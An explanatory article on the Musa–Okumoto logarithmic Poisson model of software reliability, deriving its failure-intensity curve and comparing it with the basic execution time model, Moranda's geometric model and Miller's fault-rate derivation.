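# The Musa–Okumoto logarithmic Poisson execution time model

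## Software failures, faults and execution time

The Musa–Okumoto model is a statistical model of how often a program fails while its developers find and repair its defects. Its inventors, John Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, presented it to the International Conference on Software Engineering in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement* (1984). Engineers use such models to judge, from the failures they have seen so far, how reliable a program is and how much more testing it needs. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) gives the standard definition of reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment.

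### Failures and faults

The payment machine in a car park might calculate the fee by subtracting the hour of arrival from the hour of departure, which works unless a driver stays past midnight. The mistaken line of code is a *fault*, and each wrong fee the machine charges is a *failure*. The fault has existed since the programmer wrote the line, but it causes no failures until someone stays past midnight, and it may then cause only one or hundreds.

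To count failures, Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, divide a program's operation into runs, each of which turns inputs into outputs and uses processor time. A failure occurs when the outputs depart from the requirements. A correct answer that arrives later than the requirements allow is also a failure. Counting failures therefore requires first settling what the software should do. In *Software Reliability Modeling*, a workshop paper from about 1979, Musa left it to the customer to define which departures are unacceptable, and he reported that, as a side benefit, customers and developers began talking to each other about it.

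After a failure, the developers look for the fault that caused it and change the code. The same fault may cause more failures before they fix it, but the models discussed here do not count these repeats. The number of failures counted is therefore close to the number of faults discovered. It may differ from the number of faults removed, because some repairs do not work. Musa accounted for this with the ratio of net faults repaired to failures detected, which seemed to him to be about the same across similar working environments.

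### The operational profile

A program's failure rate depends on how it is used as well as on its code. If a payment machine has a fault triggered by customers leaving after midnight, a machine running identical code will fail far more often outside a theatre than outside an office block, because more theatre customers leave that late.

The *operational profile* describes how the software is used by giving the inputs it receives and their relative frequencies. Lyu calls the inputs that trigger a fault its "fail set". How often the fault causes failures depends on how many inputs are in the set and how often users supply them. A fault with a large fail set in a rarely used part of the program can therefore cause failures at the same rate as one with a tiny fail set in a heavily used part.

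Software failures can be treated as random because engineers cannot foresee which input will come next or where the faults lie. A program does the same thing every time it is given the same input in the same state, so its failures are not random in the way that radioactive decay is. Norman Schneidewind, another founder of the field, often met the objection that probability therefore does not apply. In an interview printed by Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, he answered that someone who knew everything about the program and its inputs would not need probability, but that the space of possible inputs is so large that one can treat the failures as random.

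If testers choose test cases in proportion to the operational profile, the failure rate they measure is the one users will experience. In practice, they usually save time by not repeating common inputs and look for inputs likely to cause failures. An hour of testing is then equivalent to several hours of use. Musa and Ackerman describe a Hewlett-Packard study of a computer terminal's built-in software, in which the failure rate under test was about 48,000 times the rate in customer use. The study inferred field failures from installed revisions, so it would have missed failures that were never fixed, and the true factor may have been smaller. Still, when the engineers applied the factor to a second terminal, they predicted failures in 1.41 per cent of units per year and observed 1.58 per cent.

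### Why Musa measured processor time

According to Lyu, software reliability models used only calendar time until 1975. Suppose that testers run a program for 40 hours of processor time in one week and see 20 failures, then run it for two hours the next week and see one. The failure rate per calendar week has dropped by 95 per cent only because the program ran for less time; the rate per hour of processor time is still 0.5 failures.

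*Execution time*, written τ, is the processor time the software has spent running. Musa and Ackerman prefer it to calendar time because software "that is never executed never fails." A failure rate measured in calendar time depends on both how prone the program is to fail and how heavily it is used, and usage varies from week to week and from project to project. Lyu thinks this is why calendar-time modellers kept finding that each project needed its own curve.

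Musa came to the problem from practice. He had been a naval officer and then spent about 15 years on Nike Zeus, an anti-missile project at Bell Laboratories, where, he told Cusick, the state of the art was basically guessing when the software would be ready. He began work on reliability in 1973. By his own account he borrowed from models by Martin Shooman and by Zygmund Jelinski and Paul Moranda, and changed the clock. (Cusick's own narrative credits him with introducing calendar time, which is the wrong way round; the words he quotes from Musa have it right.)

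*A theory of software reliability and its application* (Musa, 1975) presents a way to estimate, before a project starts, how much execution time of testing it will take to reach the project's goal for mean time to failure, the average running time before the next failure. A second component converts execution time into calendar time, since managers need a date. As testing goes on, the theory uses the running times between failures to revise both estimates. Musa had applied the theory to four medium-sized projects when he published it, and to more than 20 systems by about 1979. *Validity of Execution-Time Theory of Software Reliability* (Musa, 1979) checked most of the theory's assumptions against data from development projects and a working computation centre.

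Lyu finds "substantial evidence" that execution time works better than calendar time, though one of the three studies he cites is by Musa and Okumoto themselves. The case for execution time does not depend heavily on these studies, because software cannot fail when it is not running. However, a figure in failures per processor hour applies only to a processor of a given speed. Many organisations also cannot measure processor time directly, so they use a substitute such as logged hours at the terminal or the number of transactions. The substitute is adequate as long as it increases in proportion to execution time.

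### Counting failures with a Poisson process

Taxis in a city break down at unpredictable times but at a fairly steady average rate. Statisticians model such events with a *Poisson process*, in which events occur one at a time and the number in one interval is independent of the number in any separate interval. The process is homogeneous if the average rate stays constant and *non-homogeneous* if it changes over time, as it should when people are repairing the software.

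Two functions describe the process. The *mean value function*, μ(τ), is the expected cumulative number of failures by execution time τ. The actual count climbs in jumps of one, and μ(τ) is the smooth curve that it would follow on average if one could repeat the whole history many times. The *failure intensity*, λ(τ), is the expected number of failures per unit of execution time at a given moment. It is the slope of the first:

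λ(τ) = dμ/dτ

Once the mean value function is known, so is every probability in the model. Take an interval from τ1 to τ2 and write m for the number of failures expected in it, m = μ(τ2) − μ(τ1). The probability of exactly n failures is

P(n failures) = m^n · e^(−m) / n!

Setting n to zero leaves the rule that matters most for reliability:

P(no failure) = e^(−m)

If the expected number of failures in an interval is m, the probability of no failure is e^(−m). To see why, suppose the interval is divided into k thin slices, each with a probability of about m/k of containing a failure. The probability that all k slices are free of failures is then (1 − m/k)^k, which approaches e^(−m) as k grows.

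For software that nobody is repairing, such as code fixed permanently in a device, the failure intensity is a constant λ and the chance of running for a time τ without failure is e^(−λτ). A program that fails on average once in 100 hours has a chance of e^(−1), or 37 per cent, of running for the next 100 hours without failure, which is lower than people tend to guess.

A Poisson model assumes that the numbers of failures in separate intervals are independent, which may not hold in practice. If the first month of testing turns up unusually few failures, more faults than expected are still in the program, and the second month should produce more failures than expected. A Poisson model doesn't account for this, because its intensity follows a fixed curve in τ regardless of how many failures have occurred. Lyu defends a related assumption, that one failure does not make another more or less likely,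 by citing a study in which Musa looked for correlations in failure data from 15 projects and found no significant ones.

### The basic execution time model

What remains is to choose a curve for μ(τ), and this is where assumptions about repair come in. Musa's earlier model, now known as the *basic execution time model*, assumes that every repair lowers the failure intensity by the same amount. Let λ0 be the *initial failure intensity*, the value when observation begins, and ν0 the total number of failures expected if the software ran for ever. Each failure, with its repair, then takes away λ0/ν0, and the intensity falls in a straight line as failures accumulate:

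λ = λ0(1 − μ/ν0)

Since λ is the slope of μ, this is a differential equation. The number of failures still to come, ν0 − μ, shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so it decays exponentially. That gives

μ(τ) = ν0(1 − e^(−λ0τ/ν0))

λ(τ) = λ0 e^(−λ0τ/ν0)

Musa and Ackerman give the example of a system that failed 98 times in 11.03 processor hours of testing. They fitted the curve and estimated ν0 at 105, with 95 per cent confidence limits of 101 and 115, and λ0 at 12.97 failures per hour of ordinary use. They treated an hour of this testing as equivalent to two hours of use, so the initial intensity in testing was twice λ0, or about 25.9 failures per hour. Each repair therefore reduced the intensity by 25.9/105, or about a quarter of a failure per hour. At 11.03 hours the formula gives the 98 failures observed and a test intensity of about 1.7 per hour. The expected number of failures in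 the next hour of testing is 1.5, and the probability of none is e^(−1.5), roughly 22 per cent.

Repairs bring equal improvement only if all faults cause failures equally often. This happens when the size of each fault's fail set and the frequency of the inputs in it balance out to the same rate. Lyu warns against the common misreading that users must supply all inputs equally often. Even without that requirement, the condition is demanding for real software. Musa and Ackerman grant that the assumptions may not always hold but maintain that the results are usually useful anyway. They see the model's main advantage as letting people relate its parameters to things they know before testing starts. Musa, for instance, estimated the number of faults from the size of the program.

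Other researchers arrived at nearly the same model. In Jelinski and Moranda's version, from the early 1970s, the failure intensity drops by a fixed amount at each actual repair and stays constant between repairs. Okumoto and Amrit Goel published a version in 1979 in which the intensity declines smoothly. Lyu regards all of these models as indistinguishable for practical purposes. They share a weakness in estimating the total number of failures. Several statisticians showed that the estimate is sometimes barely above the number of failures already seen, which makes the software look almost finished, and that for other data no finite estimate exists.

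### Finite and infinite totals

In the basic model, μ(τ) levels off towards ν0. Musa and Ackerman's system can be expected to fail only about seven more times, however long it runs. Models whose expected failure count approaches a limit are called *finite-failure models*. In an *infinite-failure model*, the expected count grows without bound as execution time increases. The distinction comes from a classification scheme that Musa and Okumoto published in 1983.

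The failure intensity can fall towards zero whether a model predicts a finite or an infinite total number of failures. The total depends on how fast the intensity falls. Similarly, the terms of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … both shrink towards zero, but the first sum never exceeds 1, while the second grows without limit because its terms shrink more slowly.

Musa and Okumoto had both worked on finite-failure models before their 1984 paper. In it, they dropped the assumption that each repair improves the program equally, but kept execution time, the Poisson process, the unchanging operational profile and the initial failure intensity λ0. Some faults cause failures much more often than others, especially, as Musa and Ackerman point out, when the operational profile is highly uneven and a few kinds of input make up most of the traffic. Faults in the busy parts of the program tend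 to cause failures early, and repairing them helps a great deal. Later repairs fix faults that users rarely encounter, so each one helps less. Musa and Okumoto therefore let the improvement per repair shrink exponentially as repairs accumulate, which makes μ(τ) logarithmic and removes the ceiling ν0.

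## The assumption about repairs and the logarithmic curve it gives

Musa and Okumoto express the shrinking benefit of repairs in one equation. Let μ be the expected number of failures up to some moment. The failure intensity at that moment is then

λ(μ) = λ0 e^(−θμ)

where λ0 is the initial failure intensity and θ is the *decay parameter*. Raising μ by one multiplies the intensity by e^(−θ). If θ is 0.02, the multiplier is about 0.98, so each expected failure, with the repair that follows it, takes about 2 per cent off the intensity.

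Each repair lowers the failure intensity by the same percentage throughout testing, so the absolute reduction gets smaller as the intensity falls. If a program starts at 10 failures per processor hour and each repair lowers the intensity by about 2%, the first repair lowers it by about 0.2 failures per hour. Once the intensity has fallen to 1 failure per hour, a repair lowers it by only about 0.02. In the basic execution time model, both repairs would lower the intensity by the same amount.

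### The other assumptions

The equation describes only the average course of testing. To get probabilities from it, Musa and Okumoto assume that failures follow a non-homogeneous Poisson process. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so if the expected number of failures is 55, the standard deviation is √55, or about 7.4, and a count anywhere from 40 to 70 would not be surprising. A Poisson process also rules out simultaneous failures, which is a problem for software that fails in bursts. Lyu mentions the compound Poisson process, an extension that allows several failures at once.

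The operational profile has to stay the same, because λ0 and θ describe a program under one pattern of use. Many teams test one feature at a time, and when they move to a new feature the failure intensity may jump, which a single falling curve cannot reproduce.

The model also assumes that after every failure, developers try to repair the fault that caused it. Musa and Ackerman allow for repairs that don't work. Since θ describes the average effect of a repair, a team whose repairs often don't work will have a smaller θ than one whose repairs usually do. If the team stops repairing faults, the failure intensity stays constant and the curve no longer applies.

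Musa and Ackerman derive the logarithmic model from the assumption that some faults are more likely than others to cause failures. In his 2012 lecture slides, *Software Reliability Modeling*, Steven Zeil wrongly applies the opposite assumption to this model. His "standard assumptions" for every model include one that all faults in a severity class have the same chance of being encountered.

### Deriving the curve

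The equation gives the intensity in terms of expected failures, whereas a test manager knows how many hours the program has run. To find μ as a function of execution time τ, start from the fact that the intensity is the slope of μ:

dμ/dτ = λ0 e^(−θμ)

Multiply both sides by e^(θμ), so that everything containing μ is on the left:

e^(θμ) dμ = λ0 dτ

Integrate from the start of observation, when μ and τ are both zero:

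(e^(θμ) − 1)/θ = λ0τ

Multiply by θ and add 1:

e^(θμ) = 1 + λ0θτ

Taking logarithms and dividing by θ gives the mean value function:

μ(τ) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ0θτ)

For the intensity, go back to λ = λ0 e^(−θμ). The line before last shows that e^(−θμ) is 1/(1 + λ0θτ), so

λ(τ) = λ0/(1 + λ0θτ)

At τ = 0 this equals λ0, as it should. Early in testing, when λ0θτ is much smaller than 1, ln(1 + λ0θτ) is close to λ0θτ, so μ is close to λ0τ. This is the expected number of failures without repairs, which makes sense because hardly any repairs have been made yet.

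Turning the formula for the intensity upside down makes it easier to remember:

1/λ = 1/λ0 + θτ

1/λ is roughly the average wait for the next failure. It grows linearly, by θ hours for every hour the program runs. In the basic model, 1/λ grows exponentially, which is eventually much faster.

The word "exponential" causes some confusion because it fits both models. Intensity falls exponentially with execution time in the basic model, but in the logarithmic model it falls exponentially with the expected number of failures so far, and therefore much more slowly in time. Musa and Okumoto's 1983 classification uses the same two relationships, sorting finite-failure models by how intensity depends on time and infinite-failure models by how it depends on the expected number of failures.

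Lyu's notation can also mislead, because he uses β0 for different quantities in the basic and logarithmic models. In the basic model it is the total number of failures. He writes the logarithmic curve as β0 ln(β1t + 1), where β0 is 1/θ and β1 is λ0θ. Here β0 is the expected number of failures over which the intensity falls to 1/e, or 37 per cent, of its previous value. With θ = 0.02, β0 is 50, but a program can easily pass 50 failures on its first day of testing, so β0 is not a total.

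### A worked example

Suppose a program starts at λ0 = 10 failures per CPU hour and has θ = 0.02. Then λ0θ is 0.2, and the two formulas become

μ(τ) = 50 ln(1 + 0.2τ)

λ(τ) = 10/(1 + 0.2τ)

After 10 hours, 1 + 0.2τ equals 3, so the expected number of failures is 50 ln 3, or about 55, and the intensity is 10/3, or about 3.33 per hour. The table compares these values with those of a basic model that has the same initial intensity and a total of ν0 = 100 expected failures.

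| Execution time (CPU hours) | Logarithmic: expected failures | Logarithmic: failures per hour | Basic: expected failures | Basic: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 55 | 3.33 | 63 | 3.68 |
| 100 | 152 | 0.476 | just under 100 | 0.00045 |
| 1,000 | 265 | 0.050 | 100 | effectively 0 |

At 10 hours the logarithmic model has a slightly lower failure intensity than the basic model, because its first repairs each remove about 0.2 failures per hour, while every repair in the basic model removes 0.1. After about 35 failures the logarithmic model's intensity is down to 5 per hour, and a repair removes 2 per cent of that, or 0.1, the same as in the basic model. Its later repairs remove less than 0.1, and from about 12.6 hours the basic model has the lower intensity.

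The expected counts stay close for longer. Over the first 27 hours they are never more than 9 failures apart, which is little more than the ordinary scatter in a Poisson count of around 90. A team that had seen 90 failures could easily be unable to tell which curve its program was following. By 100 hours the choice of model matters a great deal, because the expected number of further failures over the next 100 hours is about 33 in the logarithmic model and about 0.005 in the basic one.

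The two programs differ just as much in how long they take to reach a given failure intensity. The basic program takes 53 hours to get down to 0.05 failures per hour, while the logarithmic one takes 995 hours.

The logarithmic program improves so slowly late in testing because two things go wrong together. When the intensity has halved, failures arrive half as often, so developers get half as many chances per hour to make a repair. Each repair also takes off half as much as before. The improvement per hour is therefore a quarter of what it was. In symbols,

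dλ/dτ = −θλ²

In the basic model only the first effect is present, so halving the intensity halves the improvement per hour.

The example uses the same λ0 for both models to isolate the effect of the repair assumption. Musa and Ackerman point out that λ0 means the same thing in each model but usually has a different value, so curves fitted to the same failures would agree better over the testing period than these do.

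### The long run

As τ grows, the term 1/λ0 in the equation for 1/λ becomes insignificant next to θτ. The intensity therefore approaches

λ(τ) ≈ 1/(θτ)

and λ0 has dropped out. In the example the approximation is poor at 10 hours, where it gives 5 failures per hour and the true value is 3.33. At 100 hours it is 5 per cent too high, and at 1,000 hours only half a per cent.

The initial failure intensity has little effect on the intensity after long execution. Three programs with θ = 0.02 that start at 1, 10 and 100 failures per hour have intensities of 0.0476, 0.0498 and 0.0500 after 1,000 hours. The third program's intensity falls fastest at first because it fails so often, and developers make a repair each time. It drops from 100 to 10 failures per hour in only 4.5 hours, with about 115 failures, and then follows exactly the second program's curve, 4.5 hours behind.

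This holds only for programs with the same θ. A program that starts out worse because it contains more faults would probably also have a smaller θ, since each repair removes a smaller share of its faults. Halving θ doubles the long-run intensity, so that program could still be failing more often 1,000 hours later.

In the equation λ = λ0 e^(−θμ), the intensity halves when e^(−θμ) halves, which takes ln 2/θ expected failures. In the example that is 0.693/0.02, or about 35. This number is the same for every halving, but each halving takes twice as much running time as the one before. The intensity falls from 10 failures per hour to 5 in the first 5 hours, and the next four halvings take 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours. Once testing is well under way, each halving roughly doubles the total time the program has run. Ten halvings bring the intensity to just under 0.01 failures per hour and take about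 347 expected failures and 5,115 hours.

The intensity can always halve again, and each halving takes 35 failures, so the expected count grows without limit even though the intensity tends to zero. Similarly, the terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … tend to zero, but their sum grows without limit.

The growth is extremely slow, however. Solving the mean value function for τ gives the running time needed to reach an expected count of N:

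τ = (e^(θN) − 1)/(λ0θ)

For N = 1,000 in the example, this comes to about 2.4 billion hours, or 277,000 years on one processor. A program with a single user would, for practical purposes, never reach 1,000 failures. But execution time adds up across every copy of a program. If a million computers ran it day and night, and each repair reached all of them at once, they would reach that total in about 100 days.

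### Expected failures and observed failures

In Musa and Okumoto's equation, μ is the *expected* number of failures, which depends only on execution time. The equation does not include the number of failures a team observes. With λ0 = 10 and θ = 0.02, the intensity after 10 hours is 3.33 failures per hour whether the program has failed 40 times or 70. People often summarise the model by saying that each failure cuts the failure rate by a fixed percentage, which is a good way to remember it but not quite what Musa and Okumoto assumed.

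The intensity also falls between failures, when nobody is changing the code. At 100 hours it is 0.476 per hour, which gives the program a chance of nearly 40 per cent of running for the next two hours without failing. Even if it does, the model puts the intensity at 102 hours at 0.467.

The same distinction separates Jelinski and Moranda's model, in which the failure rate depends on the actual count, from Goel and Okumoto's, in which it depends on the expected count. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, calls the two mathematically equivalent. They have the same average curve, but their failure rates differ when the actual count departs from the expected count by chance.

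Paul Moranda had already published a model in which each observed failure cuts the rate by a fixed percentage. It dates from 1975 and goes by the name of the geometric de-eutrophication model (eutrophication is the choking of a lake by excess nutrients, and debugging was supposed to resemble cleaning the lake up). According to Boland and Singh (2003), in *A birth-process approach to Moranda's geometric software-reliability model*, Moranda proposed it to answer some of the objections to the model he had developed with Jelinski. Tian (2023), in course slides on software reliability, gives the rate at which the program fails while it is heading for its i-th failure as

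λi = λ0 φ^(i−1)

where φ is a number between 0 and 1. The rate is constant between failures and drops at each one, so a graph of it looks like a staircase whose steps get shallower. Setting φ = e^(−θ) makes each drop the same percentage as in Musa and Okumoto's model. In the example φ is 0.980, and the average wait is 0.1 hours for the first failure, 0.74 hours for the 101st and 5.5 hours for the 201st.

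Suppose two teams each test a copy of the example program for 10 hours, and by chance one team sees 40 failures and the other sees 70. In Moranda's model, the team that saw 40 has made fewer repairs, so its copy now has the higher failure rate, 10 × e^(−0.8), or 4.5 per hour. The other copy's rate is 10 × e^(−1.4), or 2.5 per hour. In the logarithmic Poisson model, both copies have a failure rate of 3.33 per hour. Moranda's result is more believable, because a fault that has not yet caused a failure is still in the program.

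Over a long test, this feedback keeps the failure count in Moranda's model close to its average. If a program has failed less often than expected, its failure rate is still high, so the count tends to catch up. If it has failed more often than expected, its rate is lower and the count grows more slowly. With these parameters, the standard deviation of the count levels off at about 5 failures. The Poisson model has no such feedback, and by 1,000 hours its standard deviation has reached √265, or about 16.

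The average counts in the two models are much closer than this might suggest, but they are not identical. Replacing the actual count with the expected count in the formula for the rate turns Moranda's model into a smooth curve. The same replacement gives exactly the right average for Jelinski and Moranda's model, because the rate there is a straight-line function of the count. Moranda's geometric rate curves upwards, so an unusually low count raises the rate by more than an equally unusual high count lowers it. In the two-team example, the average of 4.5 and 2.5 is 3.5, slightly more than 3.33. The average number of failures is therefore slightly higher than the smooth curve gives.

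Boland and Singh worked out the exact average by treating Moranda's model as a pure birth process, in which a count rises one step at a time at a rate that depends on the current count. They found that the formulas Musa and Okumoto had derived for the model with Anthony Iannino, using an intuitive argument, are only approximations and are quite far off for some failure rates.

For small θ, the logarithmic curve is nevertheless an excellent approximation to Moranda's average. One can show this by following the quantity e^(θM), where M is the actual number of failures so far. When the program fails, this quantity rises by e^(θM)(e^θ − 1), and failures arrive at the rate λ0 e^(−θM). The two factors containing M cancel, so the average of e^(θM) grows at a constant rate and after a time τ equals exactly

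1 + λ0(e^θ − 1)τ

The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so Moranda's average failure rate is never lower than the smooth one. His expected count is therefore at least (1/θ) ln(1 + λ0θτ), the logarithmic curve. The same inequality shows that it is at most (1/θ) ln(1 + λ0(e^θ − 1)τ). At 1,000 hours in the example, these bounds differ by only half a failure out of 265. The curve is a worse approximation when a single repair makes a large difference. If the first repair removes almost the whole problem, the true failure rate drops suddenly at an unpredictable moment, which a smooth curve describes badly.

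Drawing on work by Douglas Miller, Lyu treats a model's mean value function as its main characteristic and its type as secondary. He notes that Musa and Okumoto relied on this idea in 1984, when they analysed a model by Bev Littlewood and John Verrall by replacing it with a Poisson process that had a suitable mean value function. The replacement makes the mathematics far easier and is reasonable for predicting the average course of a project, but it discards what the chance results of a particular test imply about the remaining faults.

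Engineers who use the Poisson model do take the observed failures into account, because they have to estimate λ0 and θ from them. A test with unusually few failures can therefore lead them to fit a lower curve and conclude that the program is better than it is. If they knew the parameters and used Moranda's model, the same test would lead them to the opposite conclusion.

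## Which mix of faults produces the curve, and whether it needs infinitely many

The equation λ = λ0 e^(−θμ) describes the effect of repairs but not the faults themselves. Repairs bring diminishing returns whenever some faults cause failures more often than others. Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure about once an hour and 100 faults that each cause one about once in 100 hours. The program starts by failing about twice an hour, and half of these failures come from the common fault. If the first failure comes from that fault, repairing it halves the failure intensity. If it comes from a rare fault, the repair lowers the intensity by half a per cent. On average, the first repair lowers it by about 0.5 failures per hour.

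After five hours, testers have almost certainly found the common fault, while about 95 of the 100 rare ones are still in the program. A repair at this point lowers the failure rate by only 0.017 failures per hour on average.

The Musa–Okumoto model requires each repair to remove the same percentage of the failure intensity, which is a stricter condition than diminishing returns. If all faults have the same rate, the percentage grows from 1 per cent when 100 faults remain to 10 per cent when 10 remain. It stays constant only if the program has a steady supply of faults with lower and lower rates.

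### Miller's derivation

In *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, Miller (1985) derives the mix of faults needed to produce the curve. He assumes that each fault causes failures at its own constant rate r, independently of the other faults, and that developers permanently remove it the first time it causes a failure.

A fault with rate r is still in the program after τ hours with probability e^(−rτ). While it is there, it adds r to the failure intensity, so its expected contribution at time τ is r e^(−rτ). To add up the contributions of all the faults, let ℓ(r) be the density of faults by rate, meaning that the program has on average ℓ(r) dr faults with rates between r and r + dr. The failure intensity is then

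λ(τ) = ∫ r e^(−rτ) ℓ(r) dr

with the integral running from zero to infinity. In the logarithmic model this has to equal λ0/(1 + λ0θτ). Dividing top and bottom by λ0θ turns that into

λ(τ) = (1/θ) · 1/(τ + b), where b = 1/(λ0θ)

The fraction 1/(τ + b) is the integral of e^(−r(τ + b)) over all r from zero to infinity. Comparing the two integrals shows that r ℓ(r) must be (1/θ) e^(−br), and so

ℓ(r) = (1/θ) r^(−1) e^(−r/(λ0θ))

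No other density gives the same curve. The integral for λ(τ) is a Laplace transform, and two different densities cannot have the same one.

This gives the right average, but the Musa–Okumoto model also requires Poisson counts. Miller gets these by treating the faults themselves as random. The number of faults in any range of rates is Poisson, with the average given by ℓ(r), and the numbers in separate ranges are independent. Sorting the faults by the hour in which each first causes a failure is like dropping a Poisson number of balls into boxes at random, where the numbers in the boxes are independent Poisson counts. The numbers of failures in separate hours are therefore independent Poisson counts too, so the result is exactly the Musa–Okumoto model.

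The derivation explains two features that looked odd in the Poisson model. The failure intensity falls between failures, even though nobody is changing the code, because each hour without a failure makes it less likely that the program contains faults that cause frequent failures. The intensity also doesn't depend on how many failures the testers have seen. A low count may mean that the program had few faults to begin with, which would lower the intensity, or that the testers happened to miss more of them than usual, which would raise it. Under Miller's assumptions, these effects cancel exactly. The Poisson answer is much easier to defend when two teams test different programs of a similar kind than when they test copies of one program, where only luck in testing can make their counts differ and Moranda's model is the better guide.

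### Infinitely many faults and a finite failure intensity

In the running example, with λ0 = 10 failures per hour and θ = 0.02, the density is (50/r) e^(−5r). Multiplying by r and integrating gives an initial total failure intensity of 50/5 = 10 per hour, which matches λ0. But the number of faults is the integral of the density itself, which is infinite because 1/r grows too quickly as r approaches zero.

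| Faults with rates above | Expected number of faults | Failures per hour they cause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per hour (one failure in 10 hours) | 28 | 6.07 |
| 0.01 per hour | 123 | 9.51 |
| 0.001 per hour | 236 | 9.95 |
| 0.0001 per hour | 351 | 9.995 |
| 0.000001 per hour (one failure in 114 years) | 581 | 9.99995 |

The 28 faults with the highest failure rates cause about 60 per cent of the early failures. At lower rates, each tenfold drop adds another (ln 10)/θ, or about 115, faults, which together cause a tenth as many failures as the previous 115. The number of faults therefore grows without limit, while their combined failure intensity never exceeds 10 per hour.

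The factor e^(−5r) thins out the faults with high rates. Testing does the same. After h hours, the density of the remaining faults is ℓ(r) e^(−rh), which has the same form as ℓ(r) but with b + h in place of b. Miller therefore suggests reading b as a sort of previous debugging time. The example program has b = 5 hours. A program with the same θ that starts at 100 failures per hour has b = 0.5 hours. After 4.5 hours of testing, its remaining faults have the same distribution as the example program's faults at the start, so its curve joins the example program's curve 4.5 hours late.

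### The border between finite and infinite models

Miller's density belongs to a family with the formula

ℓ(r) = c r^(a−1) e^(−br)

where a is a shape parameter that controls how many rare faults there are. If a is greater than zero, the total number of faults is finite. If a is zero or less, it is infinite. (It has to stay above −1, or the rare faults alone would give the program an infinite failure intensity.) The Musa–Okumoto model has a = 0, so it is right on the border, and any increase in a, however small, makes the total finite.

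The family includes most of the older models. Positive values of a give a model that Bev Littlewood published in 1981. If a and b both grow very large while staying in proportion, all the faults end up with the same rate, which gives the models of Jelinski and Moranda and of Goel and Okumoto, and hence, under another name, the basic execution time model. When a is negative and b is close to zero, the expected number of failures grows as a power of time, a pattern that J. T. Duane and L. H. Crow had used to model reliability growth. Miller proposed treating the whole family as one model and calling it the J-M-G-O-L-M-O-D-C model, after its inventors.

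A small change in a that takes the total number of faults from finite to infinite makes little difference to the number of failures expected in a finite test. With λ0 = 10 and b = 5 hours, a program has 5,000 faults if a is 0.01 and infinitely many if a is 0 or −0.01. By 1,000 hours, the expected numbers of failures for these three values are 258, 265 and 272. The standard deviation of a Poisson count of this size is about 16, so a team could not tell which of the three programs it was testing. Miller writes that there is "no sharp demarcation" between finite and infinite models for failure data from a finite period. He adds that if the data come from Littlewood's finite model when a is close to zero, the Musa–Okumoto model may well fit them better than Littlewood's own.

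### The objection that software is finite

Critics of the logarithmic model object that a program can't contain infinitely many faults, because it has a finite number of instructions. They also say that nothing about software produces a logarithm in the way that the physics of radioactive decay produces an exponential. Thomas Downs's 1985 model of testing gives the second objection some support. For a program with two parts that testers exercise at different rates, he plotted the failure rate against the number of failures and got two segments with different slopes. A real program has many more parts, but still a finite number, so on this view its curve bends without following any particular formula.

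Musa later accepted part of the criticism. In his last book, published in 2004, he described the basic model as optimistic about the number of remaining faults and the logarithmic model as pessimistic, because the logarithmic model implies that there are infinitely many.

How much harm does the infinite total do? One way to find out is to remove every fault whose rate is below some cutoff c. The number of faults is then finite, and the integral for the failure intensity, starting at c instead of zero, gives

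λ(τ) · e^(−c(τ + b))

where λ(τ) is the intensity in the original model. The extra factor stays close to 1 until the running time approaches 1/c. With a cutoff of 0.000001 per hour, the example program has about 581 faults. After 1,000 hours its failure intensity is 0.1 per cent below the logarithmic curve, and its expected number of failures is lower by 0.05 out of 265. The two curves separate clearly only as the running time nears a million hours, when the finite program's intensity is down to 37 per cent of the logarithmic value.

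With a higher cutoff, the difference from the logarithmic model becomes noticeable sooner. If the program has no faults with rates below 0.001 per hour, it has about 236 faults in all. The expected number of failures is then 5 lower than in the logarithmic model after 100 hours, and 40 lower after 1,000.

Miller proved a more general result for any infinite list of fault rates whose sum is finite. As k increases, the failure times from the first k faults become statistically indistinguishable from those of the full list over any fixed period. He also considered programs with a fixed, finite number of faults whose rates are drawn at random from a common distribution. If the average curves of a series of such programs approach a curve that never levels off, such as the logarithm, their failure times approach those of a Poisson process with that curve. One can therefore use the Musa–Okumoto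 model for a program with a large but finite number of faults.

But these results hold for a fixed running time, and a million copies of a popular program together run for a million hours every hour. If the program has no faults that cause failures less often than once in a million hours, the logarithmic curve may fit well throughout testing and then greatly overestimate the number of failures in the field.

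Repairs can also introduce new faults. Miller's derivation leaves this out, but Wagner and Fischer (2016), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, give it as their reason for assuming infinitely many faults in their own model. If developers keep adding faults through repairs and updates, the program has no fixed total for the failure count to approach. This is a fair defence of a count that never levels off, but it doesn't explain why the count should grow logarithmically. Wagner and Fischer still had to cap the number of faults to calculate anything with their model.

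### Measured fault rates

Whether a logarithmic curve is justified depends on how fault rates are distributed in real programs. Miller's density requires about the same number of faults in every tenfold range of low rates. An ordinary project provides little evidence about the distribution, because developers repair a fault after its first failure, and a single waiting time gives a very poor estimate of the fault's rate.

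Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, avoided the problem by debugging the same programs repeatedly, so that they could measure the same faults many times. Two programmers each wrote programs for three problems. Each problem also had an older program that had been in use for some time. The experimenters ran the old and new programs on the same random inputs and treated any difference in the results as an error in the new one. They corrected each fault when it appeared and recorded how many runs it had taken to appear. Then they restored all the original faults and started again with fresh inputs. They did this 50 times for each program.

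The faults turned out to have such different rates that, in Nagel and Skrivan's view, many of the popular reliability models could not be right. They also found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as the number of corrected faults rose. That is very close to what Musa and Okumoto assumed two years later, since taking logarithms of λ = λ0 e^(−θμ) gives

ln λ = ln λ0 − θμ

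Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, added three more programmers, a fourth problem and programs in assembly language in a second round. They also reran two of the original programs with a different distribution of inputs. The nearly straight line appeared again. The times between failures were close to exponential except in the extreme tails, as one would expect if each fault causes failures at a constant rate. But successive times were not independent, and some of the correlations were high.

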